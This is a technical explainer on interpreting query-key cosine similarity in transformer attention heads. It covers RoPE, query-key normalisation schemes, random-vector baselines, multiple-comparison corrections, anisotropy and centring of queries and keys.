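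Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the pairs in Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each, and averaged them over ten Shakespeare quotations. At every layer, most of the length was in the slow pairs, with some in the fast ones, especially in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of the fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words are. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

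They suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, because the dot product within a slow pair changes little with distance. To test this, they trained models with two billion parameters from scratch and left some pairs unrotated. With the slowest quarter unrotated, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text was 4.44, compared with 4.46 for full RoPE. It rose to 4.53 with the slowest three quarters unrotated and to 4.86 with no rotation at all. The slowest pairs evidently don't need rotation, which fits the idea that they match content, but this experiment doesn't show what they match.

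The lengths of a pair's two vectors only limit how much the pair can contribute to a score. A long pair adds nothing if its vectors are at right angles, and it doesn't affect the attention weights if it adds the same large amount to every key's score. Suppose the slow pairs contribute 6 to the scores of both key A and key B, while the fast pairs contribute 4 to A's score and −1 to B's. Most of A's score comes from the slow pairs, but A receives about 148 times as much attention as B entirely because of the fast ones. Explaining why one key gets more attention than another therefore requires comparing each pair's contribution across the keys for the same query.

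### Models that normalise queries and keys

In *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, the head scales each query and key to length 1, so their dot product is their cosine. The paper's concern was that the unlimited size of ordinary dot products lets one key take nearly all of the attention. Putting a bare cosine into the softmax causes the opposite problem. With 1,000 keys, the most favourable case is one key with a cosine of 1 and 999 with a cosine of −1. The share of the best key is then

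e / (e + 999/e) = 0.73%

If the other cosines are 0, which is more realistic, it receives 0.27%. Perfectly even attention would give it 0.1%.

The head therefore multiplies the cosine by a learned number g. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) shows that for one key to receive a share p of the attention when the other n − 1 keys have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by at least the natural logarithm of (n − 1)p / (1 − p). For 90% of the attention among 1,000 keys, this gap is 9.1. If the best key has a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, g must be at least 9.1, rising to about 30 if the best cosine is only 0.3 and the rest still have 0.

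*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* sets the starting value of g to log₂(L² − L), where L is a length that 97.5% of the training sequences do not exceed. For the paper's translation data, L is between 72 and 79, so g starts at about 12.5. If L were 8,192 tokens, g would start at 26. The multiplier g has the same role as R² in heads without normalisation, but all queries and keys in a head share one value of g.

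Most recent designs use a different formula, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This gives every query and key a length of √d. The head then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and, as usual, divides the dot product by √d. If all gains are 1, the score is √d times the cosine, so it cannot exceed 11.3 when d = 128. Larger gains raise this limit. The small models in *Shortcut Before Circuit* start with gains of 2 for both queries and keys, which quadruples the scores.

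Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, list which open models normalise queries and keys. Qwen 3 applies RMSNorm to each head separately, and OLMo 3 applies it to all heads in a layer together. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 do neither.

Choi and colleagues also added the per-head version to a finished model, Qwen2.5 3B, with all gains set to 1, before training it on images and text. At the first checkpoint it scored 11 on an instruction-following test, compared with 59.9 for the original model, and it stayed behind a model trained the same way without the added normalisation. The change both removes differences in vector length and alters the scale of the attention scores, so the experiment can't show which caused the damage. It does show that switching to cosine-based attention can harm a model that learned to use dot products.

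### How gains make the lengths unequal again

Dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction, so RMSNorm without gains does not affect cosines. The gains do, because they stretch some coordinates more than others. They also give the keys different lengths again. In a simplified example without RoPE, three keys with two coordinates each all have norm 1.41 after RMSNorm, before the gains. The gains for keys are 2 and 0.5, and the query after its own gains is (1, 1).

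| Key after RMSNorm | Cosine before gains | Key after gains | Norm after gains | Cosine after gains | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1.41, 0) | 0.71 | (2.83, 0) | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| B = (1, 1) | 1.00 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 0.86 | 2.50 |
| C = (0, 1.41) | 0.71 | (0, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Key B has the highest cosine both before and after the gains, but A has the largest dot product. A's dot product is four times C's, although their cosines are identical at both stages. Cosine can therefore misrank keys even in a model that normalises them. The error is limited because the norm after the gains always lies between √d times the smallest absolute gain and √d times the largest. Anyone with the model's weights can read the gains and see how far apart the norms could be.

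Tao and colleagues point out that every token shares the same gains, so the gains cannot restore the length a key had before normalisation. In the example, A is longer than C only because of its direction, so multiplying A by ten before normalisation would not change its length afterwards.

*IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, avoids the problem by using a single learned multiplier in place of separate gains. All keys within a head therefore have the same norm, so ranking them by cosine with a query gives the same order as ranking them by attention score.

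OLMo 3 normalises a whole layer at once, which *SwiftQK* (2026) calls layerwise normalisation. The normalised model that Tao and colleagues tested does the same. Key lengths can therefore differ within a head even if every gain is 1. Choi and colleagues show that, before the gains are applied, a head's vectors have length √d only if the head's share of the layer's total squared length is exactly average. A head with a below-average share has shorter vectors and smaller scores.

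### QUEST: fixed key lengths and free query lengths

Govindarajan and colleagues designed QUEST to keep the query lengths that QK normalisation removes. It scales only the keys to length 1 and does not divide by √d, so the score is ‖q‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between query and key. For each query, cosine alone determines the order of the keys, and the query's length controls how sharply attention concentrates on the highest-scoring ones. With QK normalisation, all queries in a head share one scale, apart from the effect of any gains.

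During training, when attending to a token helps reduce the loss, the token's key tends to get longer. This draws attention away from other tokens and weakens the learning signal they provide. Longer keys also tend to lead to longer queries, and the scores can grow until training fails. The design fixes key length so that no token can attract attention from many queries merely by having a long key.

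Govindarajan and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. A one-layer model had to find the one vector in a sequence that came from a different distribution and read off its label. In about half of the training examples, that vector also lay close to a fixed point, so a model could do fairly well by looking only for that point. Across a range of learning rates and other settings, QUEST learned the correct rule in 58% of runs. Standard attention learned it less often, and models that normalised both queries and keys almost never did.

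The paper attributes those failures to normalisation discarding the odd vector's length, which identifies it. This explanation is probably incomplete, because QUEST discards key length too. QUEST leaves query length free, but the model reads its answer from a special token whose query, in a one-layer model, is the same for every input, so the query length amounts to one learned scale. One of the failing versions also had such a scale. The difference in results more likely comes from how training proceeds than from what the trained heads can express.

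The advantage was small but fairly consistent in larger tests. The table gives a small image model's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs, and a 90-million-parameter language model's perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText-103.

| Attention | ImageNet accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% | 28.85 |
| Normalised queries only | 72.7% | 28.69 |
| Both normalised, with a gain per coordinate | 71.6% | 28.62 |
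| QUEST (normalised keys only) | 73.4% | 28.48 |

Two larger image models failed to train with standard attention under the same recipe. With QUEST, they trained without trouble and were 0.7 and 2.4 percentage points more accurate than with the version that normalises both queries and keys. The language models are tiny by current standards, and a perplexity difference of 1.3% is modest.

These results may seem to conflict with those of Tao and colleagues, who found that swapping key norms did far more harm than swapping query norms. But Tao and colleagues disturbed a model that had learned to use key length, whereas a model trained with QUEST never had it and can encode the same information in the direction of its keys. Whether key length matters to a head therefore depends on the design it was trained with:

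| Design | Key norms within a head | Does cosine rank keys as the head does? |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) | Vary freely | Not always |
| Per head, a gain per coordinate (Qwen 3) | Vary with direction, within limits | Not always |
| Whole layer (OLMo 3) | Vary with the head's share of the layer | Not always |
| Per head, one multiplier (*IMU-1*) | Equal | Yes |
| QUEST | Equal | Yes |

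In each case the cosine must come from the vectors that enter the dot product.

### Biases and shared keys

Some models, including Qwen2.5, add a learned constant vector, called a bias, after multiplying by W_Q and W_K. Recomputing queries and keys from the two matrices alone would leave it out. The bias belongs in the measurement because the head uses it. But it shifts all of a head's queries in one direction and all its keys in another, which can make every cosine in that head high or low.

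Without RoPE, the key bias would add the same amount to all of a query's scores. The softmax would cancel that amount, so the bias would change the cosines but not the attention weights. RoPE rotates the key bias along with the rest of the key, so the amount added to each score depends on the distance between the query and the key, and the softmax no longer cancels it.

Many models also save memory by letting several query heads use the same keys. If a layer has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, query heads 0 to 3 normally share key head 0. Comparing query head 3 with key head 3 would produce a plausible number, but the model never compares those two heads. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) includes the mapping in its formula for the score, and it is good practice to do the same in code.

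A shared key has a separate cosine with each of its query heads, and averaging the queries first would hide a key that matters to only one of them. To select which keys to keep, *TriAttention* estimates each key's importance for each query head, standardises the estimates within each head because their scales differ, and uses the key's highest standardised estimate.

Keys read from a KV cache need some care too. Many implementations store them after RoPE, so they belong with rotated queries.

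### Which tokens to sample

*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* compares the last 256 queries of a text with the same set of earlier keys. This makes the queries easy to compare with each other and suits the paper's focus on old tokens that a cache might drop, but the last query is never compared with a key closer than 256 tokens. A head that attends mainly to the previous few words would look less selective in this sample than it is. One head in each of four layers is also too few to describe a model's heads in general.

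Drawing pairs of tokens at random has a similar drawback, since only about 1.5% of pairs in a text of 8,192 tokens are fewer than 64 tokens apart. Bento and *TriAttention* both use distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the frequencies of RoPE are also spaced by a constant factor. When *TriAttention* used 17 of these distances to estimate how useful each key would be to later queries, Qwen3 8B solved 45.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems with a compressed cache, compared with 28.7% for 17 evenly spaced distances. When measuring cosines, it is best to report them separately for each range of distances and to use several texts, since neighbouring queries in one text are far from independent.

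The first token needs a separate decision because it is often an attention sink. Leaving it out changes a plain average of nearly 8,000 cosines by less than 0.0003, but it can change an attention-weighted average much more. Choi and colleagues found that in the late layers of two vision-language models built on Qwen3 8B, the first position receives at least 70% of the attention on average. If a query gives it 70%, removing it and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 makes each of them 3.3 times as large. Plotting the first key separately, as *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* does, keeps it visible without letting it dominate the comparison.

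## What cosine to expect from random vectors

To judge whether a measured cosine is high, a researcher needs to know what cosine to expect from an unrelated query and key. The simplest baseline treats them as independent vectors, each equally likely to point in any direction in d-dimensional space. Their cosine then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.088 for d = 128. The vectors' lengths don't affect this baseline. RoPE doesn't either, because a rotated vector is still equally likely to point in any direction.

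### The distribution of a random cosine

Suppose the key vector points along the first axis and the query vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the query scaled to length 1. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Because the mean is 0, the variance of the cosine is also 1/d.

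Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full density of a random cosine t:

f(t) = c × (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), where c = Γ(d/2) / [√π × Γ((d−1)/2)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and c is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With d = 3, the exponent is 0, so all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely. With d = 128, the exponent is 62.5, so a cosine near 0.3 is 0.28% as likely as one near 0.

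For small t, 1 − t² is close to exp(−t²), so for large d the density is close to a normal curve with variance 1/d. The normal curve slightly overstates the chance of large cosines. For exact probabilities, *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) gives a formula that most statistics software can evaluate:

probability that the cosine is at most t = I_((1+t)/2)((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2)

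Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function.

| Dimension d | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of random cosines | Corresponding angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | −0.24 to 0.24 | 76° to 104° |
| 128 | 0.088 | −0.17 to 0.17 | 80° to 100° |
| 256 | 0.063 | −0.12 to 0.12 | 83° to 97° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 88° to 92° |

The normal approximation can work even when the vectors' directions are not spread perfectly evenly. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives the same approximation for vectors whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and equal variance, as long as no single coordinate dominates the dot product.

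### Head dimension, not the width of the residual stream

The d in these formulas is the head dimension. A common mistake is to use the width of the residual stream, which is much larger. In GPT-2, the stream has 768 coordinates and each head has 64. A cosine of 0.25 between a query and a key is 2 standard deviations from zero with d = 64, but would seem to be 6.9 with d = 768. In a model with a stream of 4,096 coordinates and heads of 128, the mistake multiplies the number of standard deviations between any cosine and zero by 5.7.

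Some researchers multiply W_Q and W_K together and compute dot products directly from residual stream vectors. This doesn't give a head more dimensions. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* notes that the combined matrix in GPT-2 is 768 by 768 but has a rank of at most 64. The meaning of d can also vary in theoretical papers. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) folds both matrices into the query and compares it with the token vectors themselves, so its d is the dimension of those vectors.

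### The best match among many keys

Researchers seldom report a pair they picked at random. They tend to look at the key with the highest cosine, and the highest of many random cosines can be fairly large. Among n unrelated keys, the expected number with a cosine above t is less than n × exp(−dt²/2). This limit falls to 1 at

t = √(2 ln(n) / d)

For 8,192 keys and d = 128, this is 0.375. About 5% of unrelated queries would have a best match above that value. The average best match is about 0.34 under the normal approximation and closer to 0.33 under the exact distribution.

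A top match of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable, since about 90% of unrelated queries would have at least one key that high. If the researcher had chosen the pair before looking at any cosines, the probability of a cosine that high would be about 1 in 3,600, because 0.3 is 3.4 standard deviations from zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its significance threshold for comparing text embeddings. That threshold is reasonable for one pair, but about 20 of 8,192 random keys would pass it.

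The maximum cosine grows slowly with the length of the text. With 131,072 keys instead of 8,192, the typical maximum rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) proves a slightly tighter limit, √(1 − n^(−2/(d−1))), which is 0.364 in this example. For large n, the largest absolute cosine is unlikely to be much above this limit. This holds for any arrangement of the keys, even a tight cluster, provided the query's direction is uniformly random and independent of them.

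Statisticians have the same problem with correlations, because a correlation coefficient is the cosine of two vectors after subtracting each one's mean. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) describes a search through 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people for those that predict the activity of one other gene. The predictions of a model using 25 of them had a correlation of 0.92 with that gene's activity. The paper argues that such a result is impressive only if it exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of the best fits that the same search would find in unrelated data. Even the best single measurement could reach a correlation of about 0.47 by chance, according to Zhang's version of the limit for correlations.

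Real attention scores follow the square-root rule only roughly. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence with a secret code among N = 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and asked Llama 3 8B for the code. They added up the attention each of the other sentences received, took logarithms and standardised the results. The largest value averaged 93% to 97% of √(2 ln N).

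This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the square-root rule overstates the average maximum when N is small. For N = 20, the rule gives 2.45, but the largest of 20 independent normal values averages 1.87. Ghaffari and colleagues measured 2.29. At all three sizes, the measured maximum was 17% to 23% higher than the average for independent normal values, so a threshold that assumed independent normal scores would have been too low.

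### Searching over heads and layers

When there is no real effect, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance threshold. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 5% level, which produce about 3 false positives. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 query heads each, so testing one unrelated pair of tokens in all 1,024 heads at the same level would produce about 51.

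The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The table applies it to positive cosines with d = 128, in a text of 8,192 tokens.

| What the researcher searches | Comparisons | Typical highest random cosine | Cosine needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair in one head, chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
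| One pair in all 1,024 heads | 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| One query and 8,192 keys in one head | 8,192 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| One query and 8,192 keys in all heads | 8.4 million | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Every query and its permitted keys in one head | 33.6 million | 0.46 | 0.49 |

With d = 64, the cosines in the table would be roughly 1.4 times as large. The last row applies when you plot all the cosines in a head as a heat map and pick out the brightest cell. Random vectors would produce a cosine of about 0.46 in that cell.

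The number of comparisons should include every comparison the researcher made, not only those reported in the paper. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when comparisons are dependent, as they are for neighbouring tokens, but it can then be stricter than necessary.

For a survey that lists many heads, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often more useful than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, rather than the chance of any false positive. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports every result up to and including it. In a survey of 1,024 heads, the researcher would compare the tenth smallest p-value with about 0.0005, while the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.00005 for every head.

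Another option is to choose the pair and the head on one set of texts and measure the cosine on another. This keeps a lucky search result from inflating the measurement. It doesn't remove a bias built into the head, such as queries and keys that always point in similar directions, because that bias will also appear in the new texts.

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be at right angles to one another. If small cosines are allowed, there can be many more vectors, and for a fixed limit on the size of the cosines, the number grows exponentially with d. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* uses a standard lemma: if d is at least 6 ln(2M) / ξ², there are M unit vectors whose pairwise cosines all lie between −ξ and ξ.

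The proof uses random vectors whose coordinates are each 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every vector has length 1. The cosine of two vectors is a sum of d independent terms, each 1/d or −1/d. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such a sum is far from its mean. Here it gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−dξ²/2) that a given pair's cosine falls outside the permitted range. There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the probability that this happens for any pair is below M² exp(−dξ²/2). Under the lemma's condition, this is at most 1/(8M), which is less than 1, so at least one draw satisfies every constraint.

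The lemma's constants are loose for vectors the size of a query or key. With d = 128 and ξ = 0.5, it guarantees only 103 vectors, fewer than the 128 that can be exactly orthogonal. The proof requires only that M² exp(−dξ²/2) be below 1, which allows 2,980 vectors. Drawing directions uniformly at random and using the exact distribution of their cosines instead of Hoeffding's inequality allows about 35,000. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, even the lemma guarantees more than 10²⁶ vectors with cosines no larger than 0.3.

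The paper builds groups of keys from such vectors to prove that a compressed cache must keep many tokens. The proof requires a small ξ, but the paper's formula gives ξ = 0.68 for 8,192 tokens and d = 128. At that value, the theorem sets no minimum on the number of tokens the cache must keep, so it applies only to much larger head dimensions.

Random directions are nearly orthogonal, so neither a cosine near 0 nor a narrow range of cosines shows that training has kept tokens apart. The cosines that the same paper measured in trained models span about 0.6, barely more than the 0.54 expected from uniformly random directions in 128 dimensions.

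### Statistical surprise and practical importance

A cosine no larger than chance would produce can still strongly affect attention. Suppose a query has 8,192 keys with random directions, and all the vectors have a norm of 20. The best-aligned key would have a cosine of about 0.33 by chance and receive roughly 10% of the attention, hundreds of times an even share.

A mean cosine can also be highly statistically significant and make no difference to attention. The mean cosine of 10,000 independent random pairs has a standard error of 0.0009, so a mean of 0.01 would be 11 standard errors from zero. But if a query's cosine with every key is higher by 0.01, and the keys have equal norms, the softmax cancels the increase and the attention weights stay the same.

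The random baseline doesn't show whether a competing token affects the model's answer. Ghaffari and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B always retrieved the secret code, even among 400 unrelated sentences. When two of 50 distracting sentences had the same wording as the correct one but a different code, accuracy fell to 33%, although this figure comes from only 15 trials. In this task, a couple of near-copies did far more harm than hundreds of unrelated sentences, and the random baseline describes only unrelated competitors.

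### The assumption of evenly spread directions

All of these thresholds depend on directions being spread evenly, or nearly so. For a single pair, only the query or the key needs an evenly spread direction, provided the two are independent. In trained models, both often cluster around common directions (anisotropy), so unrelated pairs can have cosines well away from zero.

Uneven spread can also widen the distribution of cosines without moving its mean. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) suggests using the inverse of the distribution's variance as an effective dimension in this case. If the cosines for a head with d = 128 have a standard deviation of 0.177 instead of 0.088, the effective dimension is 32. If the distribution otherwise keeps the same form, the typical best match among 8,192 unrelated keys rises from 0.33 to 0.61.

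An effective dimension computed from all pairs may still give the wrong maximum cosine, because the maximum depends on how many keys lie close to the query's direction. Bruno and colleagues prove that, in their model, this local density determines how sharp the softmax must be to single out the nearest keys. If the keys lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension that passes through the query's direction, that lower dimension replaces d.

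Cai and colleagues propose a test for even spread that rejects it if the smallest angle between any two vectors in a set is too small. In simulations with five coordinates, the test detected a correlation of 0.9 between coordinates more than 99% of the time but a correlation of 0.5 only 18% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of even spread. A simpler check is whether the cosines of unrelated pairs have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1/√d. If either condition fails for a head, that head needs a different baseline.

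Correcting for the number of comparisons does not solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study that found apparent responses in a dead fish because the researchers had not made this correction. The paper reproduces the error in a language model with random weights, where some activations seem to track the sentiment of film reviews. A correction would remove those results. It would not remove the paper's harder cases, where an effect far exceeds chance but is no larger than the same analysis finds in a network with random weights.

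## Baselines taken from the model itself

When a head's queries and keys are not evenly spread, a better baseline is the cosine between an unrelated query and key from the same head.

### Where queries and keys point in trained models

*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* also reports the cosine between the average query and the average key for the heads it measured after RoPE. The table gives the means over several texts and context lengths.

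| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

With d = 128, two random directions have a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17 about 95% of the time. The Llama and Ministral values are far outside this range, while the Qwen3 values are all inside it. The standard deviations across texts and lengths are between 0.03 and 0.15, so the choice of text doesn't explain the difference. We therefore can't assume that KeyDiff's finding of negative values in every head holds for other models.

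These numbers compare averages, and the cosine of a typical pair is closer to zero. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is

average cosine = R_q × R_k × (cosine between the average query and the average key)

where R_q and R_k are the lengths of the two averages. Each is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they point in all directions. If both are 0.5, a cosine of −0.7 between the averages corresponds to an average of only −0.18 over pairs. RoPE also affects the averages. Over thousands of positions, the fast pairs of coordinates turn through many full circles and largely cancel, so the averages mostly reflect the slow pairs.

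A cosine near zero between queries and keys does not show that the vectors are evenly spread, because two tight clusters at right angles to each other also give a cosine near zero. *TriAttention* found that the queries and keys of Qwen3 8B form tight clusters before RoPE.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang et al., 2026) found similar clusters in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before RoPE was applied, the cosine between two queries from the same head was generally close to 1, and so was the cosine between two keys. The average cosine between queries and keys was slightly negative. RoPE loosened the clusters. It also made the query–key average more negative, but only until the text exceeded the model's training length (2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two).

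In a head where most keys have negative scores, a cosine of 0 can be a strong match rather than a sign of "no relation". A key at right angles to the query can then receive most of the attention.

### How the common direction arises

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tracked how queries and keys change during training. They took one language model from the MultiBERT set and ran 128 samples of Wikipedia text through copies saved at different stages of training. In almost every head, the average query and the average key moved away from the origin along a shared line, tending to go in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Attention also became more concentrated as training went on. The other training runs they checked gave comparable results.

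Later measurements support part of this account. Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-Filters* that every head they tested in Llama 3.1 8B had a direction along which both the queries and the keys had a non-zero average. The queries averaged close to zero along all the other axes. In most heads of the trained models they studied, queries and keys lay on opposite sides of the origin.

Llama and Ministral fit the idea of a shared line but not the pattern by depth, since their average queries and keys are already opposed in layer 4. Qwen3 fits less well because its queries and keys have moved away from the origin, but not along the same line in the heads measured after RoPE. Qwen3 normalises queries and keys and Llama 3 doesn't, which might matter, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell. All of these later studies looked at finished models, so they test the result of training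 and not the process.

A component that all of a head's queries share can come partly from one that all tokens share in the residual stream, because the head's average query is W_Q times the average stream vector, plus any bias. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes a case in the first layer of a model, in heads whose attention depends mainly on the distance between tokens. The token embeddings lie roughly on a cone around the direction that W_Q or W_K amplifies most, so the resulting queries or keys are close to multiples of a single vector.

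It is less clear why training favours opposed clusters. Godey and colleagues suggest that sharp attention requires the drift, but they acknowledge that they show only a correlation. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* lists the question as an open problem.

### Centring

Centring means subtracting the average vector before comparing. For keys, this leaves attention unchanged. If the same vector c is added to every key, the dot product with a query q becomes

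q · (k + c) = q · k + q · c

The extra term q · c is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The cosines still change, because adding c alters each key's direction and length. The table shows this for the query (4, 2) and two keys, with d = 2.

| Vector added to both keys | Key A | Key B | Cosine of A | Cosine of B | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | −0.71 | −0.99 | 94% |
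| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.45 | −0.45 | 94% |
| (6, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 94% |

The head behaves identically in all three rows, but the cosines suggest that the query points away from both keys in the top row and closely matches both in the bottom row. The middle row, where the keys are centred, shows most clearly that the query matches A better than B.

The added vector cancels only if it is the same for every key after RoPE. A vector added before RoPE, such as a key bias, doesn't cancel. Adding a vector c to every query also changes the attention weights, because it adds c · k to each score, and c · k differs from key to key.

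Engineers already use the freedom to shift keys. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) treats the origin of the keys as an extra adjustable setting when compressing a text. *SageBwd* (2026), a method for training with low-precision attention, subtracts the average key before rounding the numbers. In its tests, training was unstable without this step, while subtracting the average query brought no consistent benefit. Those runs used QK normalisation, so normalising the keys evidently doesn't remove their common component.

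Centring also changes how to read the claim that queries never align closely with keys, because vectors with small raw cosines can align almost perfectly once centred. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* proves that a compressed cache must keep many tokens. To keep the cosines small, the proof pushes all its groups of keys one way along an axis and all the queries the other way. Suppose that each query then has a cosine of 0.3 with its own group's keys and about −0.3 with the others. The push has lowered every cosine by 0.3, which makes no difference to attention. If there are many groups, centring removes nearly everything the vectors share and leaves cosines close to 1 for matching pairs and close to 0 for the rest.

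### Splitting a score into three parts

Write q̄ and k̄ for a head's average query and average key, and q_c and k_c for what remains of a query and a key after subtracting them. Substituting q = q̄ + q_c and k = k̄ + k_c into the dot product gives

q · k = q_c · k_c + q̄ · k_c + q · k̄

Here q_c · k_c is the match between what is particular to this query and to this key. The term q̄ · k_c is a preference for certain keys that is the same for every query. The term q · k̄ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. *MpFA* (2026), a method for fast low-precision attention, relies on this identity. It centres both queries and keys before rounding them, then adds back only q̄ · k_c.

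The next table shows the split for the unshifted keys A and B from the previous example and for two queries, (4, 2) and (2, 0). The average query is (3, 1) and the average key is (−3, 0).

| Query | Key | Match | Key preference | Cancelled part | Dot product | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | A | 1 | 1 | −12 | −10 | 94% |
| (4, 2) | B | −1 | −1 | −12 | −14 | 6% |
| (2, 0) | A | −1 | 1 | −6 | −6 | 50% |
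| (2, 0) | B | 1 | −1 | −6 | −6 | 50% |

A researcher who centred both the queries and the keys and reported only the match would conclude that the query (2, 0) favours B. The head divides its attention equally, because the general preference for A offsets the better match with B. For the query (4, 2), the match alone would give A 80% of the attention instead of 94%.

The omission matters most when a head's queries are nearly identical. If all queries and keys have norm 15, d = 128, and the average query and average key each have length 14.7, in line with the clustering that *TriAttention* reports, then the centred vectors typically have length 3. Ignoring position, the match can typically change a score by at most about 0.8, while the key preference can change it by up to 3.9. A plot of centred cosines would leave out most of what determines the attention weights in such a head.

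The key preference is easy to measure because a key's dot product, averaged over all queries, is exactly q̄ · k, which differs from the preference only by a constant. *Q-Filters* (Godey et al.) estimates the preference by projecting each key onto the main direction of the queries. In Llama 3.2 1B, this projection predicted the average attention a key received, and in most heads it did so better than the key's norm.

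The split also shows a gap in the argument that drift sharpens attention by making dot products larger. As the average query and key line up, their product q̄ · k̄ grows in size, but the softmax cancels it because it is part of every score. A longer average query can still sharpen attention by magnifying the differences between keys along its direction. Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained layer and found that attention became more concentrated as they made the vector longer. This magnification probably explains their result. If so, different queries should have concentrated on largely the same keys.

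In a model with RoPE, the result depends on whether the averages are taken before or after the rotation. Averaging after RoPE makes the cancellation exact, but includes some of the effect of position in the match. If the averages are taken before RoPE and then rotated to each token's position, the product of the average query and the average key varies with distance, so it no longer cancels. This product is the distance curve that *TriAttention* uses to predict scores. Averaging before RoPE keeps position separate from content, but there are more parts to report.

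*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) avoids choosing an origin by centring scores instead of vectors. It subtracts from each score the average of that query's scores over all the keys the query can attend to. The centred score equals the logarithm of the attention weight minus the average logarithm for that query, so it changes only if the attention weights change. It still combines the match between query and key with the key preference, and it includes the effect of vector length, so it complements a cosine but doesn't replace it.

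Averages from a separate set of texts are usually good enough for centring. Godey and colleagues computed very similar main query directions from different datasets. *TriAttention* tested its averages by using them to compress the cache, and accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 45.8% whether they came from 50,000 or 960,000 tokens. Even averages from the HTML code of Google's homepage (46.2%) worked about as well as those from chat conversations (46.7%).

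### Four baselines and what they control for

Centring removes a common offset but doesn't establish how large a cosine to expect by chance. To estimate that, a researcher needs query-key pairs that keep the model's geometry but lack the relation in question.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors with matched mean and covariance | The common direction and the overall spread of queries and keys | Clusters, outliers and any link between a particular query and key |
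| Shuffled tokens | The words in the text | Word order and whatever depends on it |
| Queries from unrelated texts at the same positions | Real queries, real keys and the distances between them | The link between the query's text and the key's text |
| Untrained model | The architecture and the method of analysis | Everything the model has learned |

For the Gaussian baseline, the researcher fits one Gaussian to the queries and another to the keys, using each set's mean and covariance, then draws simulated queries and keys independently from them. A covariance matrix for 128 coordinates has 8,256 distinct entries, so estimating it takes many thousands of tokens. If the real cosines look the same as the simulated ones, the means and covariances are enough to explain them. Rare tokens with extreme vectors can make real cosines exceed the simulated ones even when the text has no effect.

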